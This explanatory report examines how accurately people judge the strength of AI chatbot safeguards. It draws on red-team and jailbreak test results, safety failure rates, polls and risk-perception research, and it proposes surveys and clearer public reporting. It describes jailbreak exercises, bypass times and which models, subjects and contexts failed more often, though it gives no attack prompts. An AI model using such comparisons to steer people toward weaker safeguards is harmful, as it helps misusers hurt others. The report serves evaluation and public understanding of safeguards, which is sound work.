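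AISI's testers got answers within hours, but bounty contestants had to get the model to complete an entire hacking task. Their attempts averaged 36 seconds, so many were probably quick tries. Contestants also couldn't automate their attacks heavily or return to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked, as a serious attacker might.

Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful help with single requests about cyberattacks. Copying a well-known jailbreak seems not to have worked for such requests at launch, although specialists could develop a new, working one within a few hours.

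### Have safeguards improved?

The best evidence of change comes from giving successive models the same test. Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

Both companies chose their own tests and wanted good results. OpenAI's figures also seem to cover only the model's own refusals, without the separate filters. This may be why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model failed to refuse 41% of the requests in OpenAI's test.

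The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, similarly found that safeguards against misuse had improved but remained fragile against sophisticated attacks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*.

### Failure rates without a jailbreak

Most people will never attempt anything like these attacks. For them, Anthropic's tests of ordinary harmful requests are more relevant. The single requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the longer tests, another Claude model played a user who tried to steer the conversation towards harm. The table shows how often Fable 5 responded badly, both through the programming interface with no system prompt and on the claude.ai website with its safety instructions:

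| Test | Programming interface | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all subjects | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Single requests, child safety | 0% | 0% |
| Single requests, suicide and self-harm | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| Conversations, child safety | 12% | 4% |
| Conversations, suicide and self-harm | 42% | 4% |

At a failure rate of 1.5%, someone who sent ten requests chosen at random from Anthropic's collection would have about an 86% chance of seeing no failures. Requests they wrote themselves might be easier or harder to handle than Anthropic's.

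The last row shows how much the setting can matter. The model failed in 42% of conversations about suicide and self-harm without the website's instructions and in 4% with them. The margins of error are wide (14 and 6 percentage points) but far too small to explain the gap. Anthropic used different standards for different subjects, so the table isn't evidence that the model handles child safety better than suicide.

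Newer models don't always do better on these tests. In September, Anthropic reported that the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models did. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A user could therefore have correctly noticed more bad replies but wrongly concluded that serious attacks had become easier.

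### What the polls measure

For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov asked 1,082 American adult citizens in early April what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do. Each person answered for 10 of 15 possible uses. On instructions for making weapons, 76% said the tools shouldn't be allowed to give them, 7% said they should, and most of the rest didn't know. Opposition was higher for instructions for making illegal drugs (86%) and for sexually explicit content involving children (92%).

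These answers show what people want safeguards to prevent. A person who wants AI companies to block weapons instructions may think the companies already do so perfectly, or that anyone can get round the block in a minute.

People's views about what AI should do can still affect what they count as a failure. Of the respondents, 54% said AI tools shouldn't provide medical information, even without a definitive diagnosis. Chatbots provide it every day, and someone who wants it blocked might see an ordinary answer about headache tablets as proof that the safeguards don't work, although the company never meant to prevent that answer.

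In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults about trust. About six in ten weren't confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

The first figure does not measure how many people think safeguards are weak. People may distrust AI companies because of privacy or jobs and still assume ChatGPT would never explain how to make a bomb. Others may trust a company more because it admits its safeguards can fail.

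Pew's results also suggest that trust depends partly on politics. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in the companies (65% versus 53%), though both groups were presumably judging much the same products. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful difference between them.

Neither set of published answers includes an estimate of how easily a safeguard fails. YouGov left 58 of its questions out of the published results, so it may have asked for one. Many respondents would have had little experience to draw on anyway, since 31% of those in the YouGov survey said they never used AI tools.

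### What people get wrong about passwords

Passwords are a useful comparison because researchers have measured both how strong people think they are and how well they resist attack. In *Do Users' Perceptions of Password Security Match Reality?* (2016), Ur, Bees and colleagues showed 165 people pairs of passwords online and asked them to compare the security of each pair, then to rate individual passwords and common ways of creating them. The researchers compared these judgements with the performance of the password-cracking tools of the time.

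Participants were usually right about what makes a password secure. Their serious mistakes were overestimating the benefit of adding digits and underestimating the danger of common phrases or keyboard patterns.

For example, people tended to think "iloveyou88" and "ieatkale88" were about equally secure, but the researchers estimated that "ieatkale88" would take four billion times as many guesses to crack. Both consist of three short words and the same two digits, but "iloveyou" is one of the most common strings in real passwords, so attackers try it early.

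To spot that difference, people needed to know what attackers already try. Participants had very different ideas about how password attacks work, which may help explain why people who recognise some good passwords still choose predictable ones.

Two chatbots may refuse a request in almost identical words, but one may have a weakness that attackers already know about, which the user can't see in the refusal. AISI's expert used a known weakness to break one system in 10 minutes.

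People probably judge chatbots less accurately than passwords, because they can read a whole password and have heard advice about passwords for years, whereas a chatbot's filters are hidden and can change without notice. We therefore can't use the password study to determine how accurately people judge AI safeguards, or whether they are too optimistic overall. But it does show that people can be right about most features of a security measure and badly wrong about a few very important ones.

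### Do people think safeguards are stronger than they are?

Some people probably overestimate safeguard strength. Most casual tests of a well-protected product end in refusals, and people who learn from a few attempts tend to act as if rare events were even rarer than they are. The belief that a product can't be broken is false for every system in AISI's report.

Beliefs that concern only plain requests may be only slightly wrong. Suppose someone thinks the Claude website almost never helps with harmful requests, meaning one time in 1,000. Anthropic measured about 15 in 1,000. This person is too optimistic by a factor of about 15, but is right that nearly all such requests fail.

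The same confidence would be a much bigger mistake about a long conversation through an app that uses the model without good safety instructions, and also a mistake about an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. People could easily make these mistakes if they judge by their experience of a well-protected website.

Pew's figures are weak evidence against this kind of overconfidence, because a person can distrust companies and still overestimate their safeguards, particularly if that distrust is unrelated to misuse.

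### Do people think safeguards are weaker than they are?

People who mainly read jailbreak threads probably underestimate safeguards, at least those on the best-protected products. They see the successes without the failures, and experiments show that many people don't correct for missing evidence. A jailbreak copied from a forum will usually fail on Fable 5. None of the 30 public jailbreaks in the June test worked, and the forum methods that Gasmi and colleagues retested in 2025 already had low success rates.

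Someone who thinks "chatbots are easy to break" would be too pessimistic about Fable. They may be closer to the truth about other products, such as Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's tests, and perhaps not pessimistic enough about a poorly protected open model.

We also don't know how many people get most of their information from such threads. If 10 people in 100 read them and become far too pessimistic, while the other 90 are slightly too optimistic, the average could fall on either side of the truth and would describe neither group well.

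### Do people misjudge which subjects and products are protected?

This seems the most likely of the three errors, because it requires only that people lack information they are unlikely to get from ordinary use.

Safeguards vary widely in strength. By Davies's figures, attacks on biological safeguards took 30 times as long as attacks on other safeguards. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Even within one category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

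Several natural ways of guessing how strong a safeguard is would help only a little. Guessing that the most dangerous subjects have the best safeguards works for biological weapons, but Fable 5 handled suicide, also a serious subject, badly in many conversations without the website's instructions. Fable's cybersecurity filter covers less than people might expect. Anthropic's draft framework for rating jailbreaks places fraud and scams without malware outside the filter's scope, although other safeguards may cover them.

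The most capable model is also not necessarily the hardest to misuse, though people might expect it to be. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more, and users can't easily see that effort.

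AISI doesn't name the two systems in its report's main comparison, so even a careful reader wouldn't learn which product to trust. FAR.AI's leaderboard names products, but few ordinary users are likely to consult it.

The evidence that people make these mistakes is still indirect. They might judge safeguards more accurately than expected by relying on a company's reputation or on news about particular products. The password study suggests that people pick up some security knowledge without understanding the technical details.

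### "It can be broken"

Pessimists can point out that experts have broken every system AISI tested. If strength means holding up in the worst case, that is a good reason to reject any claim that a safeguard is unbreakable.

"It can be broken" is true of both the system that took AISI 10 minutes to break and the one that took more than seven hours. A person who believes this equally of every product can't use it to tell which is stronger. Comparing the belief with the facts requires asking who could break the safeguard, how long it would take them, and what they would gain.

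Someone who says that Fable 5 can be broken might mean that a specialist could get it to answer some questions about cyberattacks in an afternoon, a claim that AISI's test supports well. They might instead mean that they could get it to carry out a complete cyberattack tonight by copying something from a forum, which is probably false for most people.

The time needed to bypass a safeguard can fall sharply once someone publishes a method, so a person who follows forums closely may know about a method that an old test result doesn't reflect.

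People also disagree about what counts as breaking a safeguard. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have got past its restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

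The company didn't say which model had produced the other outputs. They may have come from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own test suggests Opus 4.8 is much easier to misuse, so a user could get real help in a Fable conversation after Fable's filter had worked as intended.

Anthropic also said that persuading the model to continue after a refusal doesn't disable the separate filters. This distinction is reasonable, but also convenient for Anthropic. A parent who sees the model discuss explosives after first refusing may fairly say that a safeguard failed, even if the most important one didn't.

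Anthropic's draft framework is meant to settle such arguments by rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have scored highly. A jailbreak that produced the same reply today would score 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

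By this standard, many screenshots that look like failures would not count. The standard makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks a company should fix first. It is less useful for judging whether the public is wrong, because most people who say a chatbot was jailbroken probably mean that it did something it was supposed to refuse. To test their beliefs fairly, researchers would have to tell them what counts as a successful jailbreak before asking how often one happens.

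### How to test people's beliefs directly

Researchers could adapt Vafa and colleagues' survey to ask people how often a specific kind of attempt to bypass a safeguard succeeds, both before and after they see evidence. They could then compare the answers with measured success rates.

#### The questions

Each question would name the product, the subject and the amount of effort. One might ask, "If 1,000 people each ask this app once, in plain words, how to make a dangerous poison, how many will get instructions they could use?" Others could describe ten attempts with different wording, or an afternoon spent trying methods from public forums.

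Questions about numbers of people are easier to answer than questions about small percentages, but participants should be able to give answers below one in 1,000. They should also be able to say they have no idea, because otherwise the survey might record guesses about a subject they had never considered as beliefs.

For worst-case strength, the researchers could borrow the password study's method and ask users which of two products would take a team of specialists longer to find a universal jailbreak for. This would be safer than asking how likely the specialists would be to find one within an hour, a day or a week, because there might be only one measured time for each product, which isn't enough to estimate a probability.

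#### The evidence people see

The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would see nothing between the two sets of estimates, to show how much answers change without new evidence. The second would see one reply to a plain request, drawn at random from a large set of recorded replies. The third would read a thread of successful jailbreaks for the same product.

The researchers could describe the request in general terms, hide the harmful part of any reply, and state whether experts had judged the reply usable, so nobody would need to attempt an attack or read dangerous instructions. A separate group could judge unlabelled replies to milder requests, which would show how often people mistake an answer with no useful content for a real safeguard failure.

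Drawing replies at random would show participants refusals and failures in their true proportions, but it could leave too few failures to study. If a safeguard failed 1.5% of the time, only about 15 of 1,000 people shown one reply each would see a failure. Including a weaker product that failed 20% of the time would help, because about 200 people in a group of the same size would see a failure.

#### Scoring the answers

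If p is the probability a participant gives and q is the measured success rate, a common way to score a forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between p and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the participant's answer, so people get the best expected score by saying what they believe. The researchers could therefore base participants' pay on this score.

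The Brier score is less useful for measuring errors about rare events. Someone who says 3% when the true rate is 0.1% is wrong by a factor of 30 but adds less than 0.001 to their expected score. Someone who says 40% when the true rate is 50% adds 0.01. For the main analysis, it would be better to use the logarithm of the ratio:

error = log₁₀(p / q)

An error of 1 means the participant thinks the safeguard fails ten times as often as it does, and an error of −1 means they think it fails a tenth as often. A positive average would show that people underestimate the strength of safeguards, and a negative average would show that they overestimate it.

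The average alone would miss mistakes about which products are better protected. Suppose two participants estimate the success rates for four products:

| Product | Measured rate | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| C | 4% | 20% | 1% |
| D | 10% | 50% | 0.1% |

One participant thinks every safeguard fails five times as often as it does, but ranks the products in the correct order. Another has an average error of zero, but ranks them in reverse order. The second participant's advice would be much worse for someone choosing a chatbot for their child. The researchers should therefore report both the average error and how well each person's ranking matches the measured one.

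The changes between the first and second estimates would show what people learn from the evidence. A single random refusal should raise confidence only slightly. A selected thread should barely change a participant's estimate of how often plain requests succeed, although it could reasonably make them think public methods work better than they had assumed.

#### Measuring the true rates

The measured rates have to be precise enough to judge people's answers. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the estimate would be 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so an answer of 1.5% shouldn't count as an error. If none of the 1,000 succeeded, the logarithm couldn't be calculated, and the researchers could only say, using the rule of three, that answers above about 0.3% were probably too high.

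The researchers should make these attempts through the app the questions describe, using new accounts with no stored history. They should also measure the rates and run the survey in the same week, because an update in between could make a correct answer look wrong.

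## What helps people judge safeguards better?

Mistakes about safeguards matter mainly when people act on them. A parent who misjudges which of two chatbots has stronger safeguards may give a child the less protected one. An employer who thinks every chatbot is easy to misuse may ban a well-protected one, while one who trusts them all may allow an open-weight model with no filters. A voter who believes safeguards never improve may see no point in making companies test them. A would-be misuser who thinks safeguards are unbreakable may never try to get past them, so correcting that mistake could cause harm.

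Nobody seems to have measured how beliefs about safeguards affect any of these four decisions. Claims about safeguards can influence governments, since the US export controls on Fable 5 followed a report of a bypass that Anthropic later classed as minor. But officials made that decision, so it is weak evidence about voters. For parents, the nearest evidence comes from vaccines, which people also read alarming stories about online.

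### Counting attempts as well as successes

The simplest remedy for a one-sided thread is for people to post how many attempts they made as well as how many succeeded. The vaccine research suggests this may help less than hoped. *Tailoring interventions to suit self-reported format preference does not decrease vaccine hesitancy* describes an experiment in which Betsch and others told participants how often a fictitious vaccine caused side effects, then showed them ten personal stories from an online forum. The more of these stories mentioned side effects, the less willing participants were to be vaccinated, although they already knew the overall rate.

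Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, found that stories had the strongest effect when people described the risk without numbers, and that these descriptions best predicted what people intended to do. Someone might therefore remember that a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts and still feel and act as if it were useless.

People also tend to compare the number of cases and overlook the totals. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* reports a test in which participants judged a treatment given that 5 of 100 treated patients had died, compared with 80 of 800 untreated ones. The treatment halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but comparing 5 with 80 makes it look far more effective. Among participants who were less comfortable with numbers, 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of the others. Readers could make the same mistake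 about two chatbots if one had 5 successful jailbreaks in 100 attempts and the other had 80 in 800. Reporting both rates per 1,000 attempts (50 and 100) would make this mistake less likely.

A picture may work better than a ratio. In April 2021, US health authorities paused a Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of a serious clotting condition in about 6.8 million doses. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to present the news, starting two days after the pause. Some of the 1,052 participants read about "6 people", others about 6 in 6.8 million people or 0.0001% of people. The wording made little difference. Half of the participants also had to scroll through a picture of a million dots, one of them red. The news put this half off the vaccine by an average of 53 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 66 for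 those who saw no picture. A second experiment with 851 people gave a similar result.

The experiments measured how worried people were, not whether they understood the risk. Fansher and colleagues suggest that the picture may have worked simply by showing how large a million is.

Such a picture could reassure people too much about a safeguard. A million dots with one red one would accurately show that one in a million plain requests succeeded. But it would badly mislead people about chatbot A, the invented product with the easy bypass, because anyone who copied the bypass would succeed nearly every time.

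A count of successes doesn't show what caused them. *Statistical misreasoning in online content about vaccines* (Ordak, 2026) examined 597 Polish Facebook posts that used statistics to argue against vaccines and found that the most common error was treating a correlation as a cause (70%). A poster who reports 3 successes in 20 attempts with a new trick may be making this error unless they also say how often the same request succeeds without it.

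### Pooling users' reports

One person's attempts are usually too few to measure a failure rate, but a group can combine its results. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 cases in which people noticed and investigated an algorithm's harmful behaviour while using it.

In September 2020, a Twitter user noticed that the site's cropping algorithm had cut a picture of two people to show only the one with lighter skin. The user flipped the picture and got the same result. Others ran their own tests, including one who put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image. Twitter showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that his red tie might explain the result, a user swapped the two men's ties, and McConnell still appeared. The group had ruled out a rival explanation, which people testing alone rarely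 do. Twitter later promised to rely less on the algorithm.

Business owners on the review site Yelp suspected it of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences in its forums and attracted attention, and nearly 700 lawsuits followed, but they never proved the bias. On the travel site Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the overall score never fell below 2.5 out of 10. They were right but got little publicity. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often proof and publicity diverge, but they do show that publicity is a poor guide to whether anyone has proved a claim.

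Shen and colleagues also distinguish claims that one example can establish from claims that need a comparison. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", one case was enough to show a failure, because the app should never do that. Similarly, one verified reply is enough to show that a chatbot can give dangerous instructions. Claims that it often does so, or that it is less safe than a rival, need many attempts on both products under the same conditions.

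A website can automatically record how many prompts people try for each fault they report, which forum threads normally leave out. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a site for finding bias in AI-generated pictures and had 45 students use it. The students submitted 164 reports and tried about five sets of prompts for each one, according to the site's logs. Another 84 people checked the reports, and on average about 80% of these reviewers could understand why the student thought the pictures were harmful. Their responses don't show how common the faults were.

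The students also tended to look for the same things, and 69% of the labels they used for affected groups concerned race or gender. Users reporting on safeguards might likewise send in hundreds of attempts to get bomb-making instructions and hardly any to get help with fraud. Deng and colleagues didn't measure whether the students became better at judging how often the model failed.

Medicine has pooled reports of this kind for decades. According to *Trends in Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Safety Concerns and Adverse Event Reporting*, reports to the main US database of vaccine side effects are often incomplete and can't show that a vaccine caused a problem. Even so, publishing summaries of the serious reports can increase public trust.

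Anyone combining reports about safeguards also has to account for when people stop testing. Suppose a method works on 10% of attempts and 100 people each try it until it succeeds. Someone who succeeds on the first attempt will report a success rate of 100%, and someone who needs 20 attempts will report 5%. The average of these personal rates will be about 26%, because the quick successes raise it. Dividing the 100 successes by the roughly 1,000 total attempts gives the correct 10%. In practice, this works only if people who gave up without succeeding report their attempts too.

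### A forum claim, rewritten

For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) interviewed four people who work on responsible AI. Besides a list of failures, the interviewees wanted test reports to include what the testers had covered, how they had produced each finding, and whether an attack still worked after a fix. Four people are a small sample, but ordinary readers could use the same information.

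A typical post, invented here, might say: "New method totally breaks Chatbot C. It wrote me a perfect scam email. Their safety is a joke." A more useful version would be:

> On 14 November 2026, I tested the free Chatbot C app (version 3.2) on a new account with memory switched off. I asked for an email to trick a bank's customers into revealing their passwords. I made 20 attempts with a method from this forum and 20 in plain words, each in a new chat. A friend judged the replies without knowing which wording I had used, and counted a success only if the email was ready to send. I got 3 successes, 5 vague replies and 12 refusals with the method, and 20 refusals with the plain wording. I tested no other subject. I have sent the method to the company and won't post it here.

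A reader learns from the first post that somebody got a reply they liked. The second gives a success rate of 15%, so the method does not "totally" break the product. With only 20 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

Three successes in 20 attempts with the method, and none in 20 without it, don't establish that the method helped. If it made no difference, all three successes would still fall among its 20 attempts about 12% of the time. The same percentages in 100 attempts of each kind would be strong evidence that it helped, because chance would produce such a split less than once in 1,000 times.

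Readers can't repeat a test if the post leaves out the method, though the company can, and so could an independent group that the poster trusted with the details. The company's monitoring may flag 40 forbidden requests as an attack, so this kind of testing is better suited to mild subjects or to official programmes that permit it.

### Feedback at the moment of judgement

Few people will keep records like these, but a product could give them useful information as they use it. Password meters, which rate a new password as someone types it, are the best-studied example. Many are inaccurate, so Ur, Alfieri and colleagues built one that simulates an attacker's guesses and explains what makes a password weak (*Design and Evaluation of a Data-Driven Password Meter*, 2017). They tested versions of it on 4,509 people.

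When password rules were lax, people who saw the full feedback created passwords 44% stronger than those who saw none. A coloured bar with explanations helped more than the bar alone, and removing the bar while keeping the explanations made no significant difference. When the rules were strict, feedback had no significant effect on strength, perhaps because the rules already forced people to choose good passwords.

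The researchers measured the passwords people made, not their beliefs about security. Only 31.5% of participants said they had learned anything new from the explanations, so some may simply have followed the advice.

A chatbot could explain why it refused or answered a request. After a refusal, it might say which filter blocked the request and that a single refusal is weak evidence of how it handles other subjects. After a general answer about explosives, it might say that the company allows such information, so the user doesn't mistake the answer for a failure. But attackers would see the same messages, and someone who learned which filter blocked each version of a request could work out how to get past the filters much faster. A fixed explanation on a help page would reveal less, but fewer people would read it.

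Unlike a password meter, which can examine the whole password, a chatbot can't work out its worst-case strength from one message. Any rating it displayed would have to come from earlier tests.

### Simulated experience

People could also learn from those tests by sampling the results. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) gave participants seven well-known probability problems, with and without a simulation that showed outcomes one at a time. Even people who knew little statistics answered accurately after watching the outcomes.

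Experience is "kind" when what people see fairly represents what happens. Forum threads don't provide this, because posters choose which outcomes to share. A safeguard simulator could provide it by drawing recorded results at random. It would show only whether each request succeeded, so users wouldn't have to send forbidden requests or read dangerous replies.

The simulator would have to keep people watching long enough to see rare failures. The students in Haifa who learned about gambles by clicking stopped after a median of 15 clicks. If a safeguard failed once in 1,000 attempts, a user who clicked 15 times would have only a 1.5% chance of seeing a failure, so the simulator would leave most users overconfident. They would need about 3,000 clicks for a 95% chance. Showing 1,000 results per click would solve this, although it would feel less like personal experience and more like the picture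 of dots.

A second button could show results from tests of public jailbreaks. For chatbot A, the first button would almost always show refusals, and the second would almost always show successful jailbreaks. This would demonstrate the difference between the two meanings of strength better than most explanations. Hogarth and Soyer studied probability problems and investment decisions, so it is still unclear whether this would work for safeguards.

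### Learning by building

Someone who has written rules for a chatbot and watched it break them might expect less of other people's rules. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, came close to testing this in workshops where 115 children and teenagers built 119 chatbots. The students revised the rules more often than any other setting, in 31% of all their changes.

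An AI judge rated 62% of the replies it examined as following all or most of the rules in the chatbot's settings. That figure may not apply to ordinary products, because the workshop software was designed to insert errors when a student's instructions were vague. It also may not apply to safeguards, which are meant to prevent harm, because the researchers designed the rules field for matters such as which topics a chatbot should cover.

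In surveys, the older students said they understood AI better after the workshops than before and felt more able to build a trustworthy chatbot. The researchers didn't ask how reliably the students thought a chatbot would obey its rules, and they had no comparison group, so the surveys can't show whether the students' beliefs about limits became more accurate.

Building a chatbot may also create false confidence. One student told a chatbot to always double-check its information, saw the words "double check" in its displayed reasoning, and concluded that the rule had helped a lot, though those words don't show that the answers had improved. The researchers also found that middle school students trusted their chatbots more than the chatbots' behaviour justified.

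With a small change, the workshop could test students' beliefs directly. Students would write a rule, predict how many of 20 messages from classmates would make the chatbot break it, and then count. Repeating the exercise would give them feedback on their predictions, which casual users almost never get.

### Results that a lay reader can use

Much of the information that people need is already public, but it is scattered across developers' system cards and outside testers' technical reports. A short summary for Fable 5, based on the tests from June 2026, could say:

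- On the website, about 15 in 1,000 plain harmful requests got a bad response.
- On the website, about 4 in 100 test conversations about suicide and self-harm went badly.
- None of 30 public jailbreaks got harmful help with single requests about cyberattacks.
- Specialists needed a few hours to get answers to such requests.

Each line describes a different kind of attempt, so a parent could focus on the second line and an employer worried about hacking could focus on the last two. The summary would need a date, because an update could make any line wrong. It should also include a warning that up to about 10% of public jailbreaks might work, even if the 30 were a random sample of them.

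Published failure rates could help attackers by pointing them to the weakest product or subject. Companies can limit this by grouping subjects together, leaving out methods and repairing serious faults before they publish. Complete secrecy would probably do more to keep parents and employers uninformed than to stop skilled attackers, who can test the products themselves. Publishing carries more risk with unskilled people, who might not otherwise have known that another chatbot would help them.

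People may also refuse to believe a company's own figures. Pew found widespread distrust of AI companies, and a low failure rate from one of them may look like advertising. An honest rating can also seem wrong to people who don't like it. In the password trial, people who saw a stricter meter were less likely to think it was accurate.

Independent testers have less reason to overrate a product, but their findings depend on the access they get. AISI, for example, couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. A lay summary would be credible only if outside testers examined the version the public uses and were free to publish bad results that name the product.
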